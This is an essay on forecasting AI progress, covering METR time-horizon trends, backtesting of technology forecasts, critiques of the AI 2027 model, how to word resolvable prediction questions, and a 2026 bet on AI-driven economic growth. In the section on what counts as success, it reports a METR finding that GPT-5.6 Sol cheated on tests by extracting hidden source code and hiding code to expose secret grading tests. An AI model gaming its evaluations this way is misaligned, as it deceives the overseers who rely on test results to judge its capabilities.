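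METR's autumn figures allow a rough check of the table. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months (110 days). Starting from 12 hours in February, the three rates in the table would have given horizons of 62, 36 and 25 hours by early September, when OpenAI began releasing Astra. A 40-hour week is closest to the middle figure. If horizons doubled every 110 days from there, they would reach 167 hours in April 2027.

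This check is rough because the figures are second-hand, Kinniment and colleagues used a different task suite from the one that gave 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Newsroom America describes the human times for the longest new tasks as estimates. For one other recent model, the horizon also depends on how METR counts runs in which the model cheated.

### Testing a method on data it has not seen

A curve can pass close to every past point and still forecast badly, because a flexible enough curve fits random noise as closely as the trend. The usual test, called *hindcasting* or *backtesting*, is to fit the curve only to the data available at an earlier date, then compare its forecasts for the following years with what happened.

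*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) is the largest such test of technology trends. Farmer and Lafond gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For each technology, they used five successive yearly changes to forecast the cost in every later year for which they had data, then moved the starting date forward by a year and repeated this. The process produced 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, that they could check against actual costs.

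Their forecasting method treats progress as a *random walk with drift*. If *y* is the logarithm of the cost, then

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + shock

where the drift *μ* is the average yearly change and the shock is random, with a typical size *K*. Fitting a straight line in the ordinary way assumes that a bad year leaves no trace, so that costs return to the line the year after. In a random walk nothing pulls them back. A bad year shifts the whole future path, and the next year's shock comes on top of it.

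For a forecast *τ* years ahead based on *m* past yearly changes, the variance of the error is roughly

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the *τ* future shocks, each of which adds *K*² to the variance. The second comes from error in the estimated drift. This estimate is an average of *m* noisy changes, so its variance is *K*²/*m*. The forecast repeats the same error in each of the *τ* years, which multiplies that variance by *τ*². A correction factor of (*m*−1)/(*m*−3) allows for the fact that *K* is also an estimate. It doubles the variance when *m* is five and approaches 1 as the series lengthens.

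Farmer and Lafond found that the errors in their many forecasts grew about as this kind of formula predicts, once they allowed for good years tending to follow good years. That tendency can at most roughly double the variance of a long forecast. They could then attach realistic probabilities to a trend. They gave about a 5% chance that the price of solar panels would be as high in 2030 as in 2013. Experts on nuclear power, by contrast, had underestimated its American costs by a factor of about three for several decades.

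The test is biased in favor of trends because Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at each whole series, including the years they then pretended not to know. They dropped 13 others, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the start of one of these series would not have known whether the technology would be kept or dropped.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several kinds of curve by how well each predicted held-back data. It found strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures, including METR's 50% horizon. The best predictions came from a pair of straight lines on a logarithmic scale rather than a smoothly accelerating curve. One line was for ordinary models and the other for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Reasoning models started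 higher and improved two to three times as fast. This suggests that progress sped up once, when companies found a better method, rather than speeding up continuously.

### As far forward as the trend reaches back

Kokotajlo's rule of thumb is to extend a trend as far into the future as the data reach into the past. The formula gives this rule some support. When *τ* equals *m*, the two terms are equal, so future shocks and the error in the estimated drift contribute the same amount to the variance. Beyond that point the drift error contributes more, and it accounts for three quarters of the variance when the forecast extends three times the length of the record.

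How useful the forecast is at that distance depends on the size of its error relative to the expected progress. When *τ* equals *m*, the typical error is K√(2m) and the expected progress is the drift, *μ*, times *m*. If *μ* is a positive rate of improvement, the error as a share of the progress is therefore (K/μ) × √(2/m). This share is larger for noisier technologies and shorter records.

Farmer and Lafond's estimates for two technologies show how much this matters. Suppose someone has ten years of data on each technology and forecasts ten years ahead, ignoring the correction for estimating *K*.

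| | Transistors | DNA sequencing |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement, in natural logarithms | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Typical shock *K* | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Expected fall in cost over ten years | 150-fold | 4,400-fold |
| One standard error either way | a factor of 2.9 | a factor of 41 |

The rule gives a forecast for transistors that a chip company could plan around, but for DNA sequencing the range within one standard error is from about 110-fold to about 180,000-fold.

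METR's time horizon probably resembles DNA sequencing more than transistors. Across 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that faster improvement went with bigger shocks, with *K* at about three quarters of the yearly improvement plus 0.02. Even at the slow doubling time of 196.5 days, the horizon grows by 1.29 a year in natural logarithms, faster than anything in their sample. If the same relation held, *K* would be about 1.0, and a forecast one year ahead from seven years of data would typically be wrong by a factor of about three, or ten months' growth at that rate. This is only a rough indication of the possible error, because the relation comes from cost data and may not hold for time horizons or for growth this fast.

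Kokotajlo's rule also doesn't determine which window to use. It allows a forecast to reach as far ahead as the data goes back, which is two, three or seven years here, and all three dates in METR's table fall well inside those limits.

### A curve that reached infinity

The timelines model published with *AI 2027* assigned roughly 40% probability to exponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes equally long, and roughly 40% to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In mid-2025 a computational physicist went through the model's code and published a long criticism.

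The physicist's main target was the faster curve. In its central version, it began in 2025 with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. The next doubling took 4.05 months, the one after that about 3.6, and so on. The total time for all the doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

An infinite number of doublings therefore fits into less than four years.

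| 80% horizon | Doublings | Each doubling 10% quicker | Constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0 | start | start |
| 256 hours | 10 | 29 months | 45 months |
| About 130 working years | 20 | 40 months | 90 months |
| About 130,000 working years | 30 | 43 months | 135 months |
| Infinite | no limit | 45 months | never |

The starting value has no effect on when this curve reaches infinity. One Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, sixty billion times too short, and it still gave a median date of 2035 for an AI that codes better than any human. The forecast therefore depends little on measurements of how good AI is today.

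The forecasters had three reasons for projecting faster-than-exponential growth. They thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks might take fewer new skills than going from one day to two. They also noted that progress had recently sped up, and that an AI better than people at everything might have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. They were unsure of this last argument. METR scores a model on whether it succeeds, not on whether it does better than a person would, so even a superb model's horizon stays finite if it fails more often on longer tasks.

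The physicist doubted that longer tasks become easier in this way, because models have far more worked examples of short tasks to learn from. A recent speed-up could just as well be a move to a steeper straight line, which Epoch's comparison later supported. To show how little the data constrained the forecast, the physicist fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 points, and both fitted about equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months for that year.

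Another criticism was that the model sped up every curve, including the "exponential" one, to account for AI's help with research. Applied to past years, this adjustment implied that progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had separately guessed that AI tools were speeding up improvements in algorithms by only 3% to 30%.

Lifland read the criticism before it was published. He disagreed with parts of it on method, accepted others, and agreed to drop one argument for the faster curve. A revised model in June 2025 treated the 10% as uncertain instead of fixed. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were listing "huge weaknesses" in the whole approach, including strong disagreement about how far the curve should bend. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They double the uplift minus one, so an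 uplift of 1.2 becomes 1.4 after one doubling and 1.8 after two. This avoids choosing a horizon at which AI could replace programmers, but the uplift figures come partly from people's guesses about their own productivity.

The physicist seems right about the curve, which had little support in the data and took its most dramatic feature from a 10% figure that nobody had measured. But a poorly supported forecast can still turn out too slow. In November 2026, METR's figure for Anthropic was ahead of even the fastest version of the group's later model.

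### Whether the cause will last

Simple extrapolation doesn't depend on why a line went up. That is often a strength, because people are good at inventing reasons why a trend must stop. But if the cause must eventually run out, no amount of past data will show that limit in advance.

*METR Time Horizons* gives one such reason for AI. It attributes much of the faster trend to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. When reinforcement learning used only a small share of a company's computing power, the company could raise that share quickly. Going from 1% to 50% increases the computing power spent on it fiftyfold, even with a fixed budget. After that, it can't grow much faster than the budget. The post therefore predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, and describes one scenario in which the doubling time returns to seven months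 by the end of 2026. If Faisal's figure of 3.6 months is right, the doubling time had not returned to seven months by November.

The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is similarly uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, and credited most of the acceleration to help from AI itself. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. These findings don't directly contradict each other, since spending buys staff and experiments as well as training runs, but they lead to different forecasts. If spending is the cause, the pace depends on investors, who can't keep increasing their spending at the same rate for ever, whereas if AI is the cause, each improvement could speed up the next.

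Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that under the second possibility, in which the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If progress now runs at twice its old speed and stays there, the next two years will bring four years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the speed itself doubles every year, they will bring nearly nine. Zvi makes the same point about dates in general, that a small change in how fast things accelerate can move them a great deal. The available data covers only about a few months, and over that period the two paths look alike.

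METR looked for obstacles that would stop progress within 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power, and saw no evidence of serious ones. Infobae adds that METR changed its view of these obstacles several times during the investigation and had no confidence in this conclusion.

In November, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several trends separately to forecast when AI could replace a company's research staff. These included the quality of AI's judgement about which experiments to run, the speed-up that staff reported, and the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation. Their simple methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, which seem to agree closely.

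A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared two ways of forecasting a technology's cost: extending its trend over time and extending its trend against the total number of units ever produced. When one method was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong too, in the same direction and by a similar amount. Both methods had extended the same past data, and several of the November extrapolations likewise draw on the same year at the same company, much of it through METR's report. If that year was exceptional, those extrapolations will all be wrong.

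### From the benchmark to real work

Few people share METR's graph out of interest in software puzzles. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says most of the posts imply, and often state outright, that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. How well the line fits the data is not evidence for or against that claim.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal steps the way a thermometer does, where each extra degree is the same increase in temperature. METR's hours are equal units of time, but going from one hour to two may not be the same gain in ability as going from one month to two. So we can't conclude from a straight line on METR's chart that ability is growing steadily, or from a bend that it is speeding up.

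It is also unclear what horizon an AI would need to match the best human programmers. In the original *AI 2027* model, one forecaster put the requirement at an 80% horizon of six weeks, while Lifland put it at ten years. Those are about 6.3 doublings apart, or more than two years at 4.5 months per doubling. Kokotajlo later set his requirement at three years. In April 2026, AI Futures Project reported that he had cut it to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was then using, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

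Naam makes the most concrete case that the benchmark is misleading. He uses in-house figures from Google and OpenAI to calculate 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He then uses current models' scores on Epoch's general capability index to estimate their horizons on METR's benchmark. Those estimates are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure. By his reckoning, the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times too high.

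Some of that gap arises because METR times its tasks using skilled programmers who are new to the particular job. Someone who knows the job might finish up to ten times sooner. If OpenAI's hours are those of its own experienced staff, a task that METR would count as ten hours might count as one hour at OpenAI. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would still leave AI about three or four times worse on real work than the benchmark implies. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would close that remaining gap in six or seven months, compared with a year and a half without the adjustment.

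So a fixed gap only causes a delay. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, which he bases on OpenAI's 80% horizon having grown so slowly since June. The Google figures can't be used to check this because they cover only one period.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides enough data to test this roughly. Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we represent each range by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, we can use the two success rates for each month to solve for the horizon and the steepness in METR's equation for the chance of success.

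| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On these figures, Naam is right that the 80% horizon hardly moved, but the 50% horizon grew at a pace not far from METR's benchmark trend. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming reliable at short ones, as Opus 4.5 seemed to do in 2025. Whether real work is keeping up with the benchmark depends on whether a company can use an agent that fails half the time. Often it can if the result is quick to check, but often not if a person has to redo the work to find the mistake. The calculation is fragile because it fits two unknowns to two numbers and then extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those it started from.

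Naam acknowledges that METR and the AI Futures Project had already accepted part of his case, because both expected AI performance on real work to lag behind performance on the benchmark. METR tried to measure that gap with its November tasks. In one of them, according to Newsroom America, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The in-house data also have a weakness that could make progress look slower than it is. METR gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose what to hand over, and they probably hand over harder work as the agents improve. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves its models to users. If researchers had split their requests evenly between these two, the agents would have succeeded 52% of the time. If they later gave 70% of their requests to the harder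 kind, the rate would fall to 41% even if the agents had not changed. To separate changes in the agents from changes in the work they are given, a company would have to test each new model on the same set of real tasks.

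## Writing a prediction so that it can be settled

Suppose a believer and a sceptic disagree about whether AI will soon do a software engineer's job. They can't settle the claim as it stands, because "soon" has no date and "do the job" could mean that AI completes most coding tasks, that a company could manage without programmers, or that companies have actually dismissed theirs. They first have to agree on eight things: the quantity to measure, the data source, the threshold, the deadline, the test conditions, the treatment of awkward cases, the judge, and what to do if the data source disappears.

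Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues run LEAP, a monthly survey of AI forecasts, for the Forecasting Research Institute. Their paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gives two reasons for writing detailed resolution criteria. The criteria make it more likely that everyone is answering the same question, and they let someone check the answers later.

### A first draft

The believer and the sceptic first have to choose between predicting what AI can do and predicting what people use it for. They choose capability, as the LEAP researchers did when they described possible states of AI in 2030. The LEAP researchers told panelists to count a capability only if it cost no more than a professional's salary and was about as reliable as a professional. The believer and the sceptic use METR's 50% time horizon as their measure, because METR publishes it and they both trust METR. They set the threshold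 at one working month, or 167 hours, the level that Kwa and colleagues had forecast.

The deadline should fall on a date when the two views imply different answers. If the horizon keeps doubling every 110 days, it reaches 167 hours in April 2027. If the doubling time goes back to seven months, it gets there in November 2027. With a deadline of 30 June 2027, the answer would be yes under the first view and no under the second, whereas with a deadline at the end of 2028 it would be yes under both.

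A prediction also has to specify what must happen by the deadline, because measurements arrive late. When Epoch AI helped analyse a survey of 421 people's forecasts of AI progress in 2025, it first gave 66.3% as the year's best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, then changed the figure to 72.6% after publishing the results. That change would have reversed the outcome of a bet on whether the score would reach 70%. A prediction about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad also ended in a dispute over its deadline. It is safer to set two deadlines, one for the model's release and a later one for publication of the evidence.

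This gives a first draft: "Will METR publish, by 30 September 2027, a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours for an AI model released by 30 June 2027?" It has a number, a source and two dates, which many people would consider enough.

### What counts as success

A METR report (2026) shows how this draft could fail. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its own software tasks and caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another case, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests used to grade its work. METR calculated Sol's horizon in three ways.

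| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | At least 167 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

If the believer and the sceptic had written the same draft a year earlier, with dates in 2026, each could have quoted this report to claim victory. METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which favours the sceptic. But METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. For example, leaving out the runs with cheating left no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

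The threshold was also too high for the test to measure. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in that suite were meant to take 16 hours or more, so the suite could not have given a dependable answer about 167 hours under any rule about cheating. METR eventually judged that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmarks and the long-run trend. The suite METR introduced in November has longer tasks, but it may also become too easy for newer models.

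### One model with two scores

Test conditions caused similar confusion in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, whose rules the player has to work out. A model needs a program called a *harness* to show it the game, pass on its moves and manage what it can remember. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations. In that harness it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

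So the question "Will a model reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September?" had two correct answers, depending on the harness. Journalists also mixed results from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, and that TNW had published it too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should have been compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

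There are good arguments for both harnesses. ARC Prize uses the Standard one to compare different companies' models on equal terms. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that tests should use the settings customers get. Turning on two of those settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both harnesses, but whoever writes a question has to pick one before the results are in.

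"Human level" would have been a poor threshold for the same test. ARC Prize writes that people can solve all of the games, but the score also depends on how few moves a player makes, and OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set. So a model could count as human level at anything from 48% to nearly 100%, depending on who was judging.

### When the source changes

Test-makers sometimes find mistakes in their own tests. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard maths problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. In a May 2026 notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected set a month later, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If the old answer key had been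 wrong for all 19, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the old set and 100% on the new one.

The real effect was probably smaller, since some errors may not have changed the answer. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed much the same. The revision therefore posed little risk to a question about which company would lead, but a question about whether any model would reach 60% could be settled reliably only if it specified which version counted.

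A source can also disappear or change. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the persuasion risk from its models from "medium" to "high". The median forecast was 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk categories, and the survey's organisers had to void the question. OpenAI had also changed how it tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which left the answer to the question about those risks to the graders' discretion. The organisers first announced that they couldn't resolve it, but Epoch AI lists its final result as a yes.

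The LEAP researchers prepare for this with a fallback clause. They ask what share of US work hours AI will assist, according to a future version of a St. Louis Fed study "or a similar study selected by an FRI-appointed expert panel". FRI is the Forecasting Research Institute, and the wording appears in *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction market based on the LEAP question. The clause allows the question to be settled without a new version of the Fed study, but another study might measure something rather different. Even the existing study allows a wide range of answers. Murphy and colleagues gave respondents a starting figure of 2%, and a later version of the Fed study gave a range from 1.6% to 6.6%.

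Out-of-date starting figures can distort forecasts too. The 2025 survey gave respondents a combined annual revenue of $4.7 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, using an August figure for OpenAI. By the end of 2024, when the survey opened, the total was about $6.4 billion. Someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $14 billion from the first figure and $19 billion from the second. Actual revenue was $30.4 billion, so using the older figure would have made the forecast even less accurate.

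### The question in full

With these failures in mind, the believer and the sceptic could write:

> Will METR publish, by 30 September 2027, a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours for an AI model released by 30 June 2027?
>
> 1. A model counts as released once any customer outside the company that made it can use it.
> 2. The figure is METR's central estimate on the task suite it introduced in November 2026. If METR corrects or replaces that suite, its newest estimate counts.
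> 3. METR chooses the harness and the spending limit. Companies' figures for their own models do not count.
> 4. Runs in which METR detects cheating count as failures.
> 5. If METR gives only a minimum, such as "at least 100 hours", that minimum counts as the estimate.
> 6. An estimate that METR calls unreliable does not count.
> 7. If METR publishes no estimate for any model released in 2027, the judge uses the most similar published measure. If there is none, the question is void.
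> 8. A judge both parties named in advance settles any other doubt by 31 October 2027, and that decision is final.

### Trying to break it

The parties can test such a text by looking for outcomes in which one of them would win on a technicality, and Rule 6 allows one. If METR calls estimates above 100 hours on the new suite unreliable, as it did with those above 16 hours on the old one, the question cannot resolve as yes, and the sceptic wins because METR lacks long enough tasks. In that case it would be fairer to void the question or let the judge decide from other evidence, as METR did with Sol.

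The believer could also lose because nobody tested the best model. Respondents to the 2025 survey predicted the year's best score on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks. The score used to settle the question came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro and covered only five of the tasks. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if tested. METR also depends on companies for some access. OpenAI gave it special versions of Sol and had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but a company could refuse access next time. The parties could agree to answer "no" only if METR has tested a 2027 model from each of three named companies.

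Rule 2 protects both parties against errors like those in FrontierMath. Its drawback is that another 20% correction like the one in March 2026 could lower a model's result from 200 hours to 160 and change the answer from yes to no.

The sceptic might object that an estimate of 170 hours would count as a yes even if its confidence interval ran from 40 to 2,000 hours. They could require the bottom of the interval to pass 167 hours, but the result would then depend heavily on how many long tasks METR had, because more tasks make the interval narrower.

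Better wording can't fix every problem. Rule 4 covers only the cheating that METR detects, and a party who works for an AI company might influence when it releases a model. Each fix also makes the question longer and easier to misread.

### The panel that had to predict its own vote

The LEAP researchers' first report, released in November 2025, described three possible states of AI in 2030, after "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. People might well disagree in 2030 about which description had come true, so the researchers planned to have their panel choose the best match then. They asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each description, and the average answer for "rapid" was 23%.

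Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Readers pointed out that a share of people is not a probability. A politician whom everyone expects to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. Two experts with very different views could give the same answer to the LEAP question:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
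| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 30% |
| Share of the panel choosing "rapid" if it happens | 86% | 72% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | 16% | 2% |
| Expected share choosing "rapid" | 23% | 23% |

For expert A, the last row is 0.10 × 86% plus 0.90 × 16%. She thinks rapid progress is unlikely but expects many of her colleagues to believe it has happened even if it hasn't. Expert B thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as A does, and trusts the panel to recognise it.

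By early December the researchers had changed the wording, and the report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world is closest to the rapid scenario. But the new wording couldn't correct the answers already given. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster said he had answered as if asked for a probability, so the 23% is probably a mixture of answers to different questions.

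Critics also disliked the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Someone who expected less than that still had to choose "slow". One of the researchers replied that "best matching" covers such cases, and added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. If panelists can't agree on what AI does now, their vote in 2030 may not settle much.

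Still, the researchers had a good reason to ask about a vote, because they wanted a question that someone could score. One critic suggested asking two questions instead. The first would ask for each expert's own probability of rapid progress, which nobody would score. The second would ask for the chance that "rapid" becomes the panel's most common choice, which someone could score in 2030. This would have taken respondents a few more minutes and prevented most of the confusion. The institute has since asked precise and broad questions side by side. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) describes a later round in which panelists forecast both METR's time horizon and the timeline for a rapid scenario.

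### Precision and relevance

The easier a question is to settle, the further it tends to be from what people were arguing about. The believer and the sceptic could settle their question about METR's horizon and still disagree about software engineers, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions, while an engineer may spend much of the week finding out what a customer wants.

| Possible measure | Can anyone settle it? | How it could mislead |
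|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon reaches 167 hours | Yes, if METR publishes a figure | The model could still fail half the time, or fail at messier work |
| AI completes 80% of a company's own day-long coding tasks | Only if the company releases its data | Staff may hand over different tasks as AI improves |
| The number of employed programmers halves | Yes, from official statistics, after a delay | A recession could cause it, or cheaper software could create more work for programmers |
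| A leading company would sooner lay off its programmers than stop using AI for coding | Not directly | Hardly at all, since it is close to the original claim |

The last row is the AI Futures Project's definition of an automated coder. It depends on what a company would do if it had to make a choice that companies don't normally face.

A precise measure also cannot settle a disagreement if both sides expect the same result. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, a company founder who has argued that AI will take decades to match people at everything. Someone with a view like Erdil's may think benchmarks reveal less about how far AI still has to go, and so can expect scores to rise as quickly as Lifland expects, in which case a question about METR's horizon would not distinguish the two views.

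When a question is settled by published results, forecasters also have to predict what companies will disclose, not just what AI can do. Many people in the 2025 survey expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, for fear of scrutiny. Epoch thinks this is partly why the median forecast was 62% when the result was 82%.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to use several measures. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* asks about benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion, so that no single number has to represent progress as a whole. The believer and the sceptic could take the first three rows of the table and agree that any two of them settle the question. They would have to agree on that rule in advance, because the choice of rule can change the answer. Progress was at 65% or 84% of the pace predicted in *AI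 2027*, depending on how its authors calculated the average. But each extra measure also adds a source that may change or disappear.

A panel of judges could consider the original claim directly and weigh any evidence that turned up. A large panel would be expensive. LEAP pays each expert $2,000 for a full year of surveys, or about $680,000 a year if all 339 experts took part every month. A panel of five would cost much less, but one eccentric judge would have more influence. With either panel, forecasters have to predict the judges' opinions as well as the facts, and judges who have made public forecasts of their own have a reputation to protect.

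A single neutral arbiter is cheaper and can deal with events that nobody foresaw, but the parties have to trust that person before they know whom a ruling will favour. The 2025 question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks shows how much can depend on one decision. A forecaster who had given "yes" a 5% chance would not have been scored under the organisers' first announcement, but the final ruling was "yes", which made her forecast badly wrong.

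For a bet between two people, a precise measure with an arbiter for unforeseen problems is probably best, because the arbiter will rarely be needed. If the dispute is about whole jobs and someone will pay for a panel, a panel is better. In either case, the believer and the sceptic should first write down how much a "yes" would change their minds about the original claim. If the believer would go from 40% to 70% and the sceptic only from 5% to 6%, the sceptic doesn't accept METR's horizon as a measure of a software engineer's job, and they need a different question.

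## Bets: what odds and stakes reveal

Once the believer and the sceptic agree on a question and a judge, they can put money on the answer. Suppose the believer stakes $100 on yes, the sceptic stakes $300 on no, and the winner takes everything. If the believer gives yes a probability *p*, she expects to gain *p* × $300 and to lose (1 − *p*) × $100. The two amounts are equal when *p* is 25%, which is her break-even probability. In general, someone who risks an amount *a* to win an amount *b* breaks even at

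p = a / (a + b)

The believer should take this bet if she thinks yes is more than 25% likely, and the sceptic should take it if he thinks yes is less likely. Bookmakers call these odds 3:1.

In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that the strength of a belief shows in how ready a person is to act on it, and that the lowest odds she would accept on a bet are a rough measure. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed a similar theory soon afterwards. In his version, a person names a price for a ticket that pays $1 if some event happens, and someone else then decides whether she has to buy or sell at that price. Suppose she believes the chance is 50%, so she thinks the ticket is worth 50 cents. If she names 30 cents, she may have to sell it for less than that, and if she names 70 cents, she may have to buy it for more. Her safest price is therefore 50 cents, which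 matches the chance she believes the event has.

De Finetti also showed that a person's prices have to follow the rules of probability. Suppose someone would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if AI can do all office work by 2030, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it can't. A dealer could sell her both for $1.20, and she would get back only $1 whatever happened. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*.

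Ramsey thought the betting method was basically sound but inexact, because an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and because some people enjoy betting while others hate it. Bets about AI have a further problem because the event being bet on could change what money is worth.

### The growth bet of August 2026

In August 2026, five people agreed on X to bet on whether US output per person would rise by 15% within a single year at some point before the end of 2033. At the usual 2% a year, that much growth takes about seven years. The US economy last grew that fast when it was arming for the Second World War.

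The philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet that it would happen, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet that it wouldn't. They split the money into three bets.

| Bets on fast growth | Stake | Bets against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | $10,000 | Moll | $40,000 |
| Albanie | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |
| Cohen | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |

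Each bet has 4:1 odds, so the break-even probability is 20%. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the parties' summary of the terms, calls this the implied probability of fast growth, but none of them has to believe it. Suppose MacAskill puts the chance at 30% and Moll at 5%. MacAskill expects to gain 0.3 × $40,000 − 0.7 × $10,000, or $5,000. Moll expects to gain 0.95 × $10,000 − 0.05 × $40,000, or $7,500. They could have accepted the same terms if MacAskill had put the chance at 90% and Moll at one in a million. Taken at face value, the bet shows only that MacAskill's probability is above 20% and Moll's is below it. To learn more, an observer would need to know the worst odds each man would have taken, which a good negotiator doesn't reveal.

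The economist Alex Tabarrok is known for calling a bet "a tax on bullshit". In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he wrote that he didn't think either side was bluffing and would side with Moll.

The parties agreed on several clauses to stop either side from winning on a technicality. Under the most important one, which defines growth, the fast-growth side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter is at least 15% above the highest level recorded up to a year before. Comparing each quarter only with the same quarter a year earlier could have counted a recovery from a slump. If output per person fell from 100 to 80 and then rose to 96 within a year, it would have grown by 20% but still be below its old level. The clause also rules out some real booms. If AI raised output per person from 90 to 114 in the year after a recession, growth would be 27%, but output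 would be only 14% above its old peak of 100, so the fast-growth side would not win.

Another clause defines "per capita" as per human, even if government statisticians start counting AI systems as part of the population. If they did, and there were as many AI systems as people, output could double without any rise in official output per head.

The figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a US government agency that revises its estimates as more data arrive. The bet settles as soon as any release shows a winning quarter, and later revisions don't reopen it. Without a further rule, Ho could lose $200,000 on an early estimate of 15.1% that the agency soon cut to 14.8%. To reduce this risk, the parties wait for the agency's third estimate if a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%. An early estimate of 15.6% would still settle the bet, even if the third estimate turned out to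 be 14.9%, but a revision that large is less likely.

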